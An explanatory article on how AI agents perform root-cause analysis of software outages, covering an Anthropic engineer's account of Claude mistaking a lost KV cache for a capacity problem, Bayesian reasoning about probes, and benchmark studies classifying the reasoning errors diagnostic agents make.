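# Causal diagnosis errors by AI agents and when to gather more evidence

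## What it takes to diagnose a cause

Causal diagnosis means finding out why something went wrong. Engineers do it when a website starts returning errors, and doctors do it when a patient comes in with a fever. Both now hand part of the work to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads the available records, decides what to look at next and proposes an explanation. For computer systems, the work is called root-cause analysis (RCA), and a young industry is trying to automate it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie said he knew of at least ten companies whose whole pitch is an AI that does the job of an on-call engineer.

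Palcuie is one of the people whose work such a product would ease. He is on the team at Anthropic that keeps Claude, the company's language model, running, and he uses Claude to investigate its own outages. He has repeatedly seen it make one mistake that illustrates most of what makes diagnosis hard.

### The lost cache

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The naive method runs the whole text through the model again for every new token, repeating earlier computation. A KV cache avoids this by saving two lists of numbers that the model computes for each token, a key and a value, which do not change afterwards. The work then has two phases. In prefill, the machine processes the entire prompt in one pass and fills the cache. In decode, it produces the answer token by token, reading the saved numbers instead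 of recomputing them.

The saving carries over from one call to the next because a coding agent resends its whole conversation to the model at every step. In the agent sessions studied in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the median prompt held 25,600 tokens, and 98% of them had appeared in the previous call. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that on one server, prefill for a turn in the middle of a session took about 0.15 seconds with the cache and about 2 seconds without it.

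The cache can run to gigabytes, it breaks easily, and according to Palcuie, Claude's servers lose it quite often. Every conversation in progress then needs its prompt prefilled again, so the number of prefill requests jumps although no new customer has arrived. (The published transcript of the talk has "filter requests" here, almost certainly a mishearing.) The loss also causes errors, because the unplanned computation makes requests queue, and those that wait past their time limit fail. *FailSafe* (2025), a paper on keeping such servers running through hardware faults, reports that after a graphics processor failed, recomputing the lost cache alone took over 20 seconds, and the backlog then delayed other requests.

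On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double at the moment errors appear, and then both lines drop together. Every time he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that increased request volume had caused a capacity problem and that he should add servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. A note in CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude reads when it starts work, fixes this one pattern, but he says the model still confuses correlation with causation in the other 99 situations. He also worries about new colleagues, who tend to believe the answer at once and look for more machines when they should be trying to salvage the cache.

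He did not give up on the model. He divides incident work into the four steps of a loop that a US Air Force colonel devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. He rates Claude superhuman at observing because it writes database queries with almost no mistakes, runs many of them at once and reads logs as fast as they arrive. The cache mistake was an error in orienting, which means working out what the observations mean.

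His best example of observing comes from New Year's Eve 2025, when internal server errors (500s) began to climb on Claude Opus 4.5. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and it pulled the last hour of errors and found an unhandled exception in the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks without anyone hitting the bug, so Claude read some of the failing requests and found that each carried exactly 22 images. They came from roughly 200 accounts, all starting that night. Claude then searched for accounts that had signed up in the same way and found about 4,000, created at nine a minute with the same email template and provider. Some 3,800 of them had never sent a request. Claude's advice was "stop looking at the 500s, this is fraud". Palcuie says that he would have filed the errors as a bug for another team and would not have disturbed the account-abuse specialists that evening.

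On New Year's Eve Claude ran a series of queries, and the result of any one could have changed its diagnosis. In the cache case, by the engineer's account, it went straight from the graph to an answer. The talk is one engineer's recollection and gives no count of how often each happens. In an interview that QCon London (2026) published alongside the programme, he said the model sometimes finds the issue faster than he can and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior". Anthropic has since expanded Claude's role. *Claude on call* describes it as the first responder when the company's build and test systems fail, with a median of 14 minutes to a first analysis. The engineer who built that setup nevertheless writes that Claude does not always get it right the first time.

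### Symptoms, causes and the path between them

A *symptom* is an observable sign that something is wrong, such as the rising line of errors or a fever. A *root cause* is a fault whose removal would have prevented the symptoms under investigation. In the cache case, it is whatever broke the cache. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, notes that a single incident can have several root causes. Palcuie complains that when Claude drafts the report after an incident, it jumps to one, where people who know the system would list many contributing factors. The New Year's Eve errors had at least two root causes, since either fixing the image code or blocking the 200 accounts would have stopped them. Whether an investigator reports the bug or the fraud depends on whether they care about the errors or the accounts, which is why the definition refers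 to the symptoms under investigation.

The *propagation path* is the chain of steps by which a fault leads from the root cause to the symptom. Here the cache disappears, prompts need prefilling again, the prefill machines fall behind, requests queue and time out, and customers see errors. Whether a step is a symptom or a cause depends on who is looking at it. In Google's example, a slow database is a symptom to the team that runs it and a cause to the team whose website it slows. A symptom can also appear far from its cause. Palcuie describes a request that bounced around three servers until a ten-second limit ran out at the API, the outer layer that receives customers' requests. The error appeared at the API even though the delay came from the machines behind it.

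Engineers see all of this only through *telemetry*, the records a computer system keeps of itself. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, like the two lines on the graph. Logs are text messages, like the record of the image exception. Traces show the route of a single request, like the one that bounced.

A *common cause* is a third factor that produces two signals, so that they move together though neither causes the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the idea its usual form in a book that appeared in 1956. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts it, if two events occur together more often than chance would have them do, and neither causes the other, then they share a common cause, and once one takes that cause into account the correlation between them disappears. The graph therefore permits three readings:

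- More requests cause the errors. This was Claude's reading, a crowd of customers too large for the servers.
- Errors cause more requests. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the retry storm, in which programs that got no answer in time send their request again, and the repeats keep the server too busy to answer anyone on time.
- Something else causes both, as the lost cache does.

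The extra prefills crowd the machines and push some requests past their limits, so the lost cache causes some of the errors through the rise in requests. This gives little support to the capacity explanation, because the extra requests came from the lost cache and not from customers. The same pattern occurs outside language models. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes an incident in which a shock empties the cache in front of an ordinary database, and the web server then sends the database more requests than it can handle.

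A *probe* is an action that an investigator takes mainly to learn something, such as running a query, ordering a blood test or asking a patient a question. The obvious probe in the cache case is to read the cache hit rate, the share of prompt tokens that the servers find already saved. This takes little effort because the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already runs alerts on the rate and declares an incident when it drops too low (Anthropic, *Lessons from building Claude Code*, 2026).

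An *intervention* changes the system under study, either to test a cause or to repair a fault. Adding servers is an intervention. Lu and colleagues let a burst of extra sessions slow a server down, then intervened by ending those sessions all at once. Service recovered within two minutes. In a matching run where the sessions finished by themselves, the server kept getting worse. The comparison showed that the leftover sessions were sustaining the problem. Huang and Liu wiped the cache on a working server, interrupting the requests in progress but adding no customers. In one run out of five, the server stayed degraded to the end. Losing a cache can therefore do lasting damage without a rise in demand, though in their small trial it usually did not.

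The *harness* is the software that connects a model to the outside world: it decides what data the model sees and runs the commands the model asks for. Palcuie's harness includes a file that traces a request from the outer servers through the quota checks to the machines that run the model. Another file explains which tables in the company's data warehouse matter and how to find out more. The New Year's Eve investigation relied on this material. When an agent never checks the cache's hit rate, the fault may lie in the model or in a harness that gave it a graph but no way to query the cache.

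### Weighing one cause against another

Suppose an investigator has two hypotheses about the graph: demand rose, or the servers lost their cache. *Bayes' rule* gives the amount by which an observation should move her from one towards the other. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable the observation is under one hypothesis as under its rival. The probabilities in the following example are illustrative.

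She starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and sees requests and errors rise together. If demand rose, the probability of seeing this is 0.9, since more customers make more requests and overloaded servers return errors. If the servers lost their cache, the probability is also 0.9. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The graph fits Claude's answer and the rival answer equally well, so it doesn't help her choose between them, though it may count against other explanations, such as a bug that breaks requests without adding to their number.

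She then finds that the hit rate has fallen. A fall has a probability of 0.95 if the servers lost their cache and 0.10 if demand rose, so the ratio is 9.5. The odds of a lost cache rise to 9.5 to 1, a probability of 9.5 / 10.5, or about 90%. If the hit rate had held steady, the same figures would have made higher demand much more likely.

| Observation | Probability if the servers lost the cache | Probability if demand rose | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lost cache, from even odds |
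|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and errors rise together | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 50% |
| Hit rate falls | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | about 90% |
| Hit rate holds steady | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1/18 | about 5% |

The starting odds matter too. Someone who thinks a lost cache is the rarer event and starts at 1 to 4 ends at 9.5 to 4, or about 70%. Palcuie, who says he has seen this outage too many times in the past year, would start much higher, and those higher odds are part of what he means by scars and experience.

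The least certain figure in the table is the 0.10, because a real surge can sharply lower the hit rate even when the cache works properly. Slower service keeps more conversations open, their saved numbers outgrow the memory, and the server discards each conversation's share before its next turn. Huang and Liu ran twelve pairs of simulations on real servers, with identical customers in both runs of a pair except for a five-minute burst of extra ones in one run. Eleven of the twelve runs with a burst ended with a hit rate of about 0.1, compared with two of the twelve without. If 11/12 replaces 0.10 in the table, the ratio drops from 9.5 to about 1.04, and the hit rate becomes nearly as useless as the graph for diagnosis. Their burst was severe, at two and a half times the normal arrivals on a server already at about 70% of the load it could sustain, so a service with more spare capacity would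 have a figure closer to the illustrative 0.10. An investigator on a crowded server would do better to count the new sessions reaching the outermost layer, which climb in a surge and should stay flat when the cache simply breaks. Working out how much time or money any such probe is worth takes a further calculation, since it depends on how much the wrong repair would waste.

Claude's answer to the graph contained two separate errors. It named the wrong cause, and it committed to a cause before the evidence distinguished between two possibilities. Either error can happen without the other. If customers really had doubled that day, "capacity problem" would have been correct, but Claude would still have been guessing. An investigator who checks the cache hit rate, becomes 90% confident and acts may have timed her decision well, even though she will be wrong about one time in ten. An engineer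 can also decide too late. If she has seen the hit rate collapse while no new sessions arrived, and she runs another dozen queries before working on the cache, customers keep getting errors while the queries run.

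## How agents take a symptom for the cause

Palcuie knew that Claude had the cause of his outage wrong because he had seen the same outage before. To study the mistake in general, researchers need many incidents whose cause they know for certain. They also need a *trajectory* for each, the full record of an agent's steps: its reasoning, its queries and what they returned. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, collected 5,000 trajectories. (They are a different team from the Lu and colleagues who overloaded a server with extra sessions.)

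Lu and colleagues gave nine harnesses 500 cases drawn at random from RCABench, a set of 1,430 deliberately caused failures in a train-booking application. The application consists of *microservices*, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network, so a fault in one soon disturbs others. Four of the harnesses, including Claude Code, are general-purpose, and the other five are designed for root-cause analysis. All nine ran on Qwen 3.5 Plus. The team then reran the 500 cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6 using ThinkDepth.ai, one of the general-purpose harnesses.

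### Grading the links between services

Most benchmarks check only whether an agent names the faulty service. Lu and colleagues also graded its account of how the fault spread. For each case they worked out the propagation path from the record of the injected fault and the telemetry before and after it, and two reviewers checked every path. Each agent had to finish with a map of its own, showing the affected services and an arrow from each one to the next that it disturbed. Both halves of the map get a score of the same form:

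F1 = 2 × (items in both maps) / (items in the agent's map + items in the true map)

Node F1 counts services and Edge F1 counts arrows. An arrow that points the wrong way earns nothing.

If a fault spreads from a database to the inventory service, then to the shopping cart, then to the front end, the true map has four services and three arrows. An agent that misses inventory and draws database → cart → front end has found three of the four services, so its Node F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 0.86. Only one of its two arrows is right, so its Edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.40. An agent that finds all four services but draws every arrow backwards has a Node F1 of 1 and an Edge F1 of 0.

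Every harness did worse on arrows (Edge F1) than on services (Node F1). Claude Code on Qwen averaged 0.76 for services and 0.57 for arrows, and mABC, in which several agents vote on the cause, averaged 0.41 and 0.09. Part of the gap exists because one overlooked service can make two arrows wrong. The rest exists because arrows are harder to work out. An agent can list a service just by noticing that its numbers look odd, but to draw an arrow it has to decide which of two odd-looking services disturbed the other, and that decision separates a cause from a symptom. Node F1 was 16 to 43% lower in runs that ended in a wrong diagnosis than in correct runs, and Edge F1 was 43 to 69% lower.

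Even agents that named the right service often had the causal chain partly wrong. Their average Edge F1 never rose above 0.67, and switching from Qwen to Sonnet produced many more correct answers but raised it only from 0.66 to 0.67. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in an audit of 100 trajectories that had the right answer but incomplete evidence for it. In 73% of them, the agent had stopped at a log message or event that showed the symptom, without checking the setting or resource behind it. In one case, a shop's product catalogue had slowed from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed a delay in the code but never opened the code, which contained an explicit three-second pause.

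Accuracy also depends on how far the symptom is from the cause. Lu and colleagues measured this distance as the number of steps on the shortest route from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm.

| Steps from cause to alarm | Claude Code on Qwen | ThinkDepth.ai on Qwen | ThinkDepth.ai on Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 66.0% | 96.8% |
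| 5 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 85.7% |

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will reach the end of a two-step chain 81% of the time and the end of a five-step chain 59% of the time. Qwen's accuracy falls about that steeply as chains get longer, while Sonnet's hardly falls. The five-step percentages are consistent with a group of only 21 cases, of which Qwen got 12 right in ThinkDepth.ai and Sonnet got 18. The four-step results are stronger evidence because their percentages are consistent with a group of 94 cases, of which Qwen got 62 right and Sonnet got 91.

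Sonnet and Qwen did equally well on faults in web requests, which show up in traces and logs, but Sonnet found 94% of faults in resources such as processor or memory, and Qwen found 75%. Their trajectories suggest why. Sonnet checked the processor, memory or similar metrics of a specific component in 82.8% of its trajectories, and Qwen did so in 16.6%. Sonnet's next query also followed up the previous result in 54.3% of rounds (cycles of thought, query and result), against 24.9% for Qwen. Qwen tended to repeat itself instead, and about once per trajectory it followed request traces five times in a row.

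Wrong runs were also longer than right ones. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 50.7 rounds when it failed and 43.1 when it succeeded. With Sonnet, it averaged 38.2 and 30.5. Claude Code averaged 62.7 and 51.3. Some of this difference must come from the cases themselves, since hard incidents take longer and more agents fail on them. But failing agents also spent their rounds differently. They repeatedly strayed to services the fault had not affected and returned, and more of their queries came back empty. Successful agents more often stayed with a service on the path and queried it again.

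### How the wrong culprit emerges

An agent's simplest mistake is to take the most prominent symptom for the cause. Suppose a web service queries a database ten times in a row for each page, and each query becomes 5 milliseconds slower. Each page then takes 50 milliseconds longer, so the service's delay is ten times that of the database that caused it. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) uses this example to explain why ranking components by how abnormal they look can put an affected component above the faulty one. When two faults occur at once, according to *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a healthy component affected by one of them can shift more than the component that has the other. Wang and colleagues observed agents making this mistake with front ends that were returning "service unavailable" messages and with prominent processor alerts.

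Agents also blame the service that makes a call when the fault is in the service that answers it. When an inventory service refuses a connection, the error message appears in the log of the cart service that called it. The cart's response time also grows, because it includes the wait. In an example from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a web service logs "an error occurred in a downstream service", meaning a service it depends on, and the agent names the web service as the root cause. In the train-booking application, Wang and colleagues' agents blamed the services whose logs contained database errors, when the fault was in the database those services shared.

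Missing signals are harder to notice than errors, and agents often take them to mean that a component is healthy. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an online shop's cart could no longer reach the inventory service. Before the fault, the log of one running copy of the cart contained 3,205 routine messages saying that it had fetched a product's stock. During the fault, the log contained none. An agent that searches only for errors cannot see that those messages have disappeared. Wang and colleagues found that agents treated missing logs from a failed component, or an empty list of addresses where a service should have been reachable, as an absence of evidence. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) points out that in machinery with control loops, a faulty part's own signal can stay at its normal level, so operators detect the fault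 only through its effects elsewhere.

The same cart shows why an agent needs a healthy baseline for comparison. The log held 609 refused calls to inventory during the incident and 43 before it, and this rise makes the refusals a clue. If there had been 600 before the incident, the refusals would have been a long-standing problem, but an agent that read only the incident's hour could not have told the two cases apart. Some metrics also swing widely on ordinary days. The harness in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) writes rules from its past mistakes, and one example is that the number of open database sessions rises and falls with load and should never be the only basis for a diagnosis.

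An agent can mistake an effect for its cause when it doesn't check the order of events. In another example from Riddell and colleagues, memory and disk readings become abnormal at 12:15, and a log records that a background save, which copies a database from memory to disk, began at 12:20. The agent concludes that the save caused the readings. This is plausible because a background save does use memory and disk, but the save began five minutes after the readings became abnormal. An agent can also examine the wrong hours, usually because it has mixed up time zones.

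An agent can hold on to an early guess despite evidence against it. For example, an agent suspects that a Redis cache, which stores data in memory, has been evicting entries to save space. It queries the cache and finds it normal, but still names evictions as the cause in its final answer. In a less obvious case, from one of Lu and colleagues' trajectories, the agent reached the faulty service at step 37 and stayed until step 40 without looking at its metrics. It then went back to the symptom it had started from and reported the affected service as the cause.

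Finally, an agent can give a coherent explanation that the data do not support. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, call this hallucination in interpretation. Riddell and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees a memory metric marked "down" and reports high memory usage. Another of their agents attributes a shipping service's slowness to heavy disk writing on a machine that it wrongly identifies as the service's host. An agent can also produce misleading evidence through its own tests. Wang and colleagues describe one that tested a connection using the wrong port number, which specifies the service to connect to on a machine. The connection did fail, and the agent added the failure to its list of symptoms.

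### A disk fault on a storage node

These errors tend to occur together, as in an incident that Lu and colleagues took from AIOps 2025, a benchmark built around an online shop. The shop's database, TiDB, stores its data on separate nodes, and the testers injected a fault that slowed the disk of one node, tidb-tikv-0. Nothing crashed, and the only visible effect was that the slowest requests to the services that use the database got even slower.

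ThinkDepth.ai investigated with another model, Doubao. It settled on the shop's advertising service, which is noisy all the time, and never looked below the level of services to the machines that store the data. Lu and colleagues found six errors in this one run:

- The agent trusted the loudest signal.
- It made no comparison with a healthy period, which would have shown that the advertising service always looks like that.
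- It ran no check on the resources of any named machine, such as a disk.
- It never moved from whole services to the individual parts that might be failing.
- It didn't check whether the supposed cause came before the symptom.
- It gave up on a source of evidence after a query failed or came back empty.

The first error made the others easier to make. Once the advertising service seemed a sufficient explanation, the agent had little reason to check the storage node's disk metrics. The same agent found the node when it ran with a set of extra checks.

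### How often each error occurs

Lu and colleagues checked all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's wrong runs on RCABench, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen, for twelve kinds of error. The percentages are shares of the wrong runs, and they can add up to more than 100% because a run could have several kinds of error.

| Error | Sonnet (50 wrong runs) | Qwen (104 wrong runs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence the agent never gathered** | | |
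| No comparison with a healthy baseline | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| No test of the claimed link between caller and called service | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| No check on a named component's resources or restarts | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| No check whether other services show the same signal | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| No drill-down to the specific failing part | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| No check that the cause precedes the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |
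| **Evidence the agent misread** | | |
| Silence or missing data taken for health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Loudest signal taken for the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Telemetry misread so that caller and called service swap roles | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| **Reasoning that overrode the evidence** | | |
| Early guess kept despite contrary evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Invented a state outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
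| Dropped a source after an error or empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that Qwen fails mainly by omission and Sonnet by misreading. The table supports this, but its percentages are shares of each model's wrong runs, not of all 500 cases. Sonnet, the stronger model, swapped caller and called service in 86% of its wrong runs, or 43 runs, while Qwen did so in 61.5%, or 64 runs. Sonnet therefore made this mistake less often, and it accounts for a larger share of Sonnet's wrong runs only because Sonnet made so few other mistakes. Sonnet did invent states more often than Qwen, in 41 runs compared with 21. Both models had difficulty with the link between caller and called service, which fits the low scores for arrows.

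OpenRCA is a benchmark of 335 incidents in a telecom system, a bank and an online market. Kim and colleagues ran the agent that comes with it on every incident with each of five models released in 2025, for a total of 1,675 runs. In 39.9% of the runs the agent took a symptom for the cause, which they define as accepting the first anomaly it met without tracing further back. Two other errors were more common.

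| Model | Misread what the data meant | Skipped a relevant metric or component | Took a symptom for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 73.5% | 34.2% |
| Solar Pro 2 | 72.8% | 53.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.3% | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.5% | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.9% | 68.4% | 40.0% |
| All five | 71.2% | 63.9% | 39.9% |

The agent also relied on a single type of telemetry in 26.9% of runs, looked at the wrong time window in 23.3%, and failed to check a finding against another source in 18.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 mistook a symptom for the cause least often, but it also had the fewest fully correct diagnoses, perhaps because 65.5% of its runs contained faulty code and many investigations went wrong before reaching a plausible symptom.

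Riddell and colleagues tried to isolate reasoning from the other things an agent has to do. They turned the telemetry into a short list of alerts beforehand and gave the model a map of the system, so that it did not have to write code or search raw data. They ran 48,000 simulated failures on six open models, the largest with 104 billion parameters, and asked for three ranked guesses each time. From samples of the output they drew up sixteen reasoning failures:

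- **General reasoning:** inventing evidence, placing a cause after its effect, claiming a causal link that nothing supports, relying on evidence too weak for the claim, anchoring on one hypothesis, committing a logical fallacy, and self-contradiction.
- **Diagnosis:** misreading a metric, blaming the component that observed the symptom, blaming one copy of a service without evidence specific to that copy, and choosing evidence arbitrarily.
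- **Procedure:** keeping a belief that later evidence refutes, treating an imagined query result as real, long speculation, repeating the same plan without progress, and arithmetic slips.

GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the trajectories for these failures. The four that best predicted a wrong answer were anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence, and failure to give up a refuted belief. When one of the four was present, the chance of a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45% lower in relative terms. All four concern how an agent searches, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' findings on the longer, wandering runs.

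Cases in which a model blamed the observer of a symptom were slightly more likely to be scored correct. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which counted a case as correct if any of the model's three guesses was right and as a failure if any was badly reasoned. A model could name the true cause first and then also list something the fault had only affected. The result is therefore not evidence that the error is harmless.

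All these counts rest partly on the judgment of language models. In Kim and colleagues' study, Claude Code answered yes-or-no questions about each run and people verified the classifications. Lu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to retrieve evidence, but two of the researchers independently coded all 154 runs and gave identical sets of codes to 93.5% of them. Riddell and colleagues relied most heavily on a model, GPT-5. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its annotations and agreed closely, but that was only about 1% of the total. They also instructed GPT-5 not to mark a failure merely because the diagnosis differed from the true answer, which suggests that it had the true answer while judging. If so, it may have judged the reasoning behind wrong answers too harshly, which would overstate the link between failures and wrong answers.

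### Is the model or the harness to blame?

Kim and colleagues argue that the harness, which they call the agent architecture, must be the main source of the errors, because all five models they tested ran inside the same one. The models differed in maker, price and ability, yet all of them misread data in more than 66% of runs and skipped relevant material in more than 53%. Lu and colleagues reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that the model matters most. The three best harnesses in their study scored within 2 points of one another on the same model, while replacing Qwen with Sonnet in one of them added 10.8 points.

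Kim and colleagues don't fully establish that the agent harness kept the error rates high. Their models shared a harness, but they also shared a benchmark and a generation of training methods, and any of the three could have been responsible. The benchmark could well be the cause. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) sorts misses on OpenRCA into those where the model failed to use a signal in the telemetry and those where no available source contained the signal. Every model would fail on incidents of the second kind, whatever the harness. Isolating the harness's effect would require changing it while holding the models fixed, which Kim and colleagues did only in small experiments. One of these let the agent's two halves exchange more information, which reduced the errors between them.

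Larger studies have since supported much of what Kim and colleagues concluded. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* ran four newer models in several harnesses. In the OpenRCA agent, accuracy stayed between 14.9% and 24.0% whichever model it used. In an ordinary coding agent with nothing added for diagnosis, accuracy ranged from 20.3% to 51.2%. GPT-5.5 was the best model in the coding agent but reached only 16.8% in the OpenRCA agent. Bi and colleagues found the same split with three even newer models. Simple harnesses that let the model choose every query reached 65 to 77%, while five published diagnosis agents reached 16 to 53%.

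A likely reason is that many specialised harnesses restrict what the model can see. In the OpenRCA agent, one part plans the investigation and another writes and runs the code. The planner sees only a summary of the results, so it can't tell when the summary is wrong. Another harness that Bi and colleagues tested makes the model follow written procedures. If the chosen procedure has no step for reading logs, the model never reads them, however capable it is.

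When the harness places few limits on the model, the choice of model affects accuracy more than the choice of harness. Wang and colleagues ran eleven models in one simple loop on cases from an online shop, and the share of fully correct diagnoses ranged from 21% to 78%, though some very small models widened that range. When they ran one model, GLM-5.1, in five fairly open harnesses, the share ranged only from 76% to 86%. The harness still affected how thoroughly GLM-5.1 worked: depending on the harness, it collected all the evidence needed to prove its diagnosis in 64% to 83% of the shop cases and 36% to 81% of the train-booking cases.

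Lu and colleagues' data fit this picture better than their phrase "dominant lever" does. They apply the phrase only to the best harnesses, which all allow open-ended investigation. Across all nine harnesses, each running Qwen, accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 79.6%, and that spread is more than three times the gain from switching to Sonnet. The harness also influences which mistakes occur. On another benchmark, they compared the mix of errors in wrong runs, using a measure on which 1 means identical proportions. The same harness on two different models scored 0.950 on average, while different harnesses scored 0.767.

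An engineer whose agent keeps naming symptoms as causes should first check what the harness lets it query and how much of each result it sees. If the agent can already freely query the metrics, logs and traces, a stronger model is likely to help more than rearranging the harness again, though the Sonnet runs suggest that a stronger model will still sometimes confuse the caller with the service it called.

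## How often agents find the true cause

Published success rates for root-cause agents range from under 10% to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked the agents to find and which answers they accepted as correct, so a score means little unless the reader knows both.

### How a benchmark is made

Testers usually get incidents with a known cause by breaking a working system on purpose. For Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues set up the online shop and the train-booking application on a four-machine cluster run by Kubernetes, software that starts and connects programs across many machines. They simulated customers using both applications. They collected 57 types of fault, ranging from a wrong database password to a bug in the code, from Kubernetes documentation, developer forums and research papers.

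Three AI agents then created each incident. One wrote a plan, one restored the system to health and carried out the plan, and one checked that the fault had taken effect and produced symptoms. The check is necessary because Kubernetes often works around damage. If the testers bar new programs from one machine, for example, Kubernetes may start them on another, and nothing goes wrong. The researchers dropped 46 of the 800 plans because they never produced stable symptoms, which left 754 incidents.

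Testers also have to record the telemetry, because a live system varies from run to run and two agents that investigate the same fault on different days may see different symptoms. Wang and colleagues ran the diagnostic commands in advance and saved the outputs, about 600 per shop incident and 1,700 per train-booking incident. The agent chooses which commands to run and receives the saved outputs. It can't change the system, so the benchmark measures diagnosis but not repair.

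The last step is to decide which answers count as right. In the shop incidents, GPT-5 named the faulty component in 86% of cases, the type of fault in 69%, and both in 68%. Wang and colleagues use the 68% figure as its accuracy. If they had scored only the component, the same runs would have been 86% accurate.

### OpenRCA since 2025

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 335 incidents and scores them strictly. Each question covers half an hour of telemetry and asks for the faulty component, the reason it failed, the time the fault began, or some combination of these. An answer is correct only if every requested item is right, with the time accurate to within 60 seconds, so an agent that names only one of two causes scores zero.

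The leaderboard on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) lists two results from January 2025, both using the benchmark's own harness. Under all-or-nothing scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11.3% and GPT-4o scored 9.0%. With partial credit, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, at 17.9% against 17.3%. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists an all-or-nothing score of 34.9% for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Better models explain only part of the rise. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* describes RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into workflows. Running on DeepSeek-V3, a much older model than Opus 4.6, it solved between 34% and 47% of cases in each of the three companies, or about 39% of all 335. Without its file of rules for handling particular faults, it solved only about 12%. Knowing how a particular bank's databases normally behave would help a new employee too, but the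 resulting score depends as much on the file as on the model.

What an agent is asked to find affects its score as much as the rules file does. When researchers later took 14 OpenRCA incidents and asked only which component was the cause, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ranked the right one first in 65.5% of cases. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and the researchers had also removed incidents with defective data.

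### Ninety screened incidents

Those 14 incidents come from RCAtlas, which Bi and colleagues published in October 2026. They screened 542 incidents from eight public datasets and rejected 194. In 69 of the rejected incidents, the supposedly healthy period before the fault already showed problems, and in 56, neither a model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault in the telemetry. They selected 90 cases from the incidents that passed.

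Each method received the time of the incident, a list of components and the telemetry, and returned a ranked list of suspects. An answer counted as right if the first suspect was a root cause. If a dataset listed a whole service as the root cause, naming one running copy of it also counted. The methods didn't have to give the reason or the time, so these scores should look higher than OpenRCA's. A random guess was right 5.5% of the time.

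| Method | How it investigates | Right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes and runs its own code | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | The model writes database queries | 72.8% |
| One-shot | One call with a prepared package of evidence | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | The model follows written procedures | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | One main agent with expert helpers | 49.3% |
| OpenRCA's agent | A planner directs a code writer | 43.3% |
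| DecompRCA | The model reorders a list made by a program | 28.5% |
| mABC | Several agents vote | 15.6% |
| NSigma | Statistics only, the best method without a language model | 38.9% |
| RCD | Statistics only, the worst | 5.9% |

The figures for methods that use a language model are averages over three mid-tier models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), though Codex and mABC each ran on only two of them. Codex did even better on stronger models, with 87.0% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.7% on GPT-6 Astra.

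Bi and colleagues examined how the methods handled one incident to see why the simple harnesses won. In that incident, the shop's cart could no longer reach the inventory service. Kubernetes refused calls to inventory because it had no running program to send them to. Inventory logged no errors because it had stopped receiving calls.

Flow-of-Action must classify an incident before it can pick a procedure. Running on Luna, it classified this one as a "microservice incident", which matched a general procedure with no log step. It therefore missed the cart's refused calls and blamed the cart in its first round. mABC started at the shop's entrance and followed the calls that each service was still receiving. Inventory was receiving none, so mABC also stopped at the cart. NSigma looks for metrics that have risen far above normal, but inventory's request count had collapsed, so it ranked 372nd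 out of 373.

The SQL agent, running on the same model, found the true cause. It counted failing calls by service, which led it to the cart, then searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines about refused connections to inventory. Before answering, it checked inventory's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. One-shot could not request more evidence, but it also found the cause because the evidence it was given happened to include the log line.

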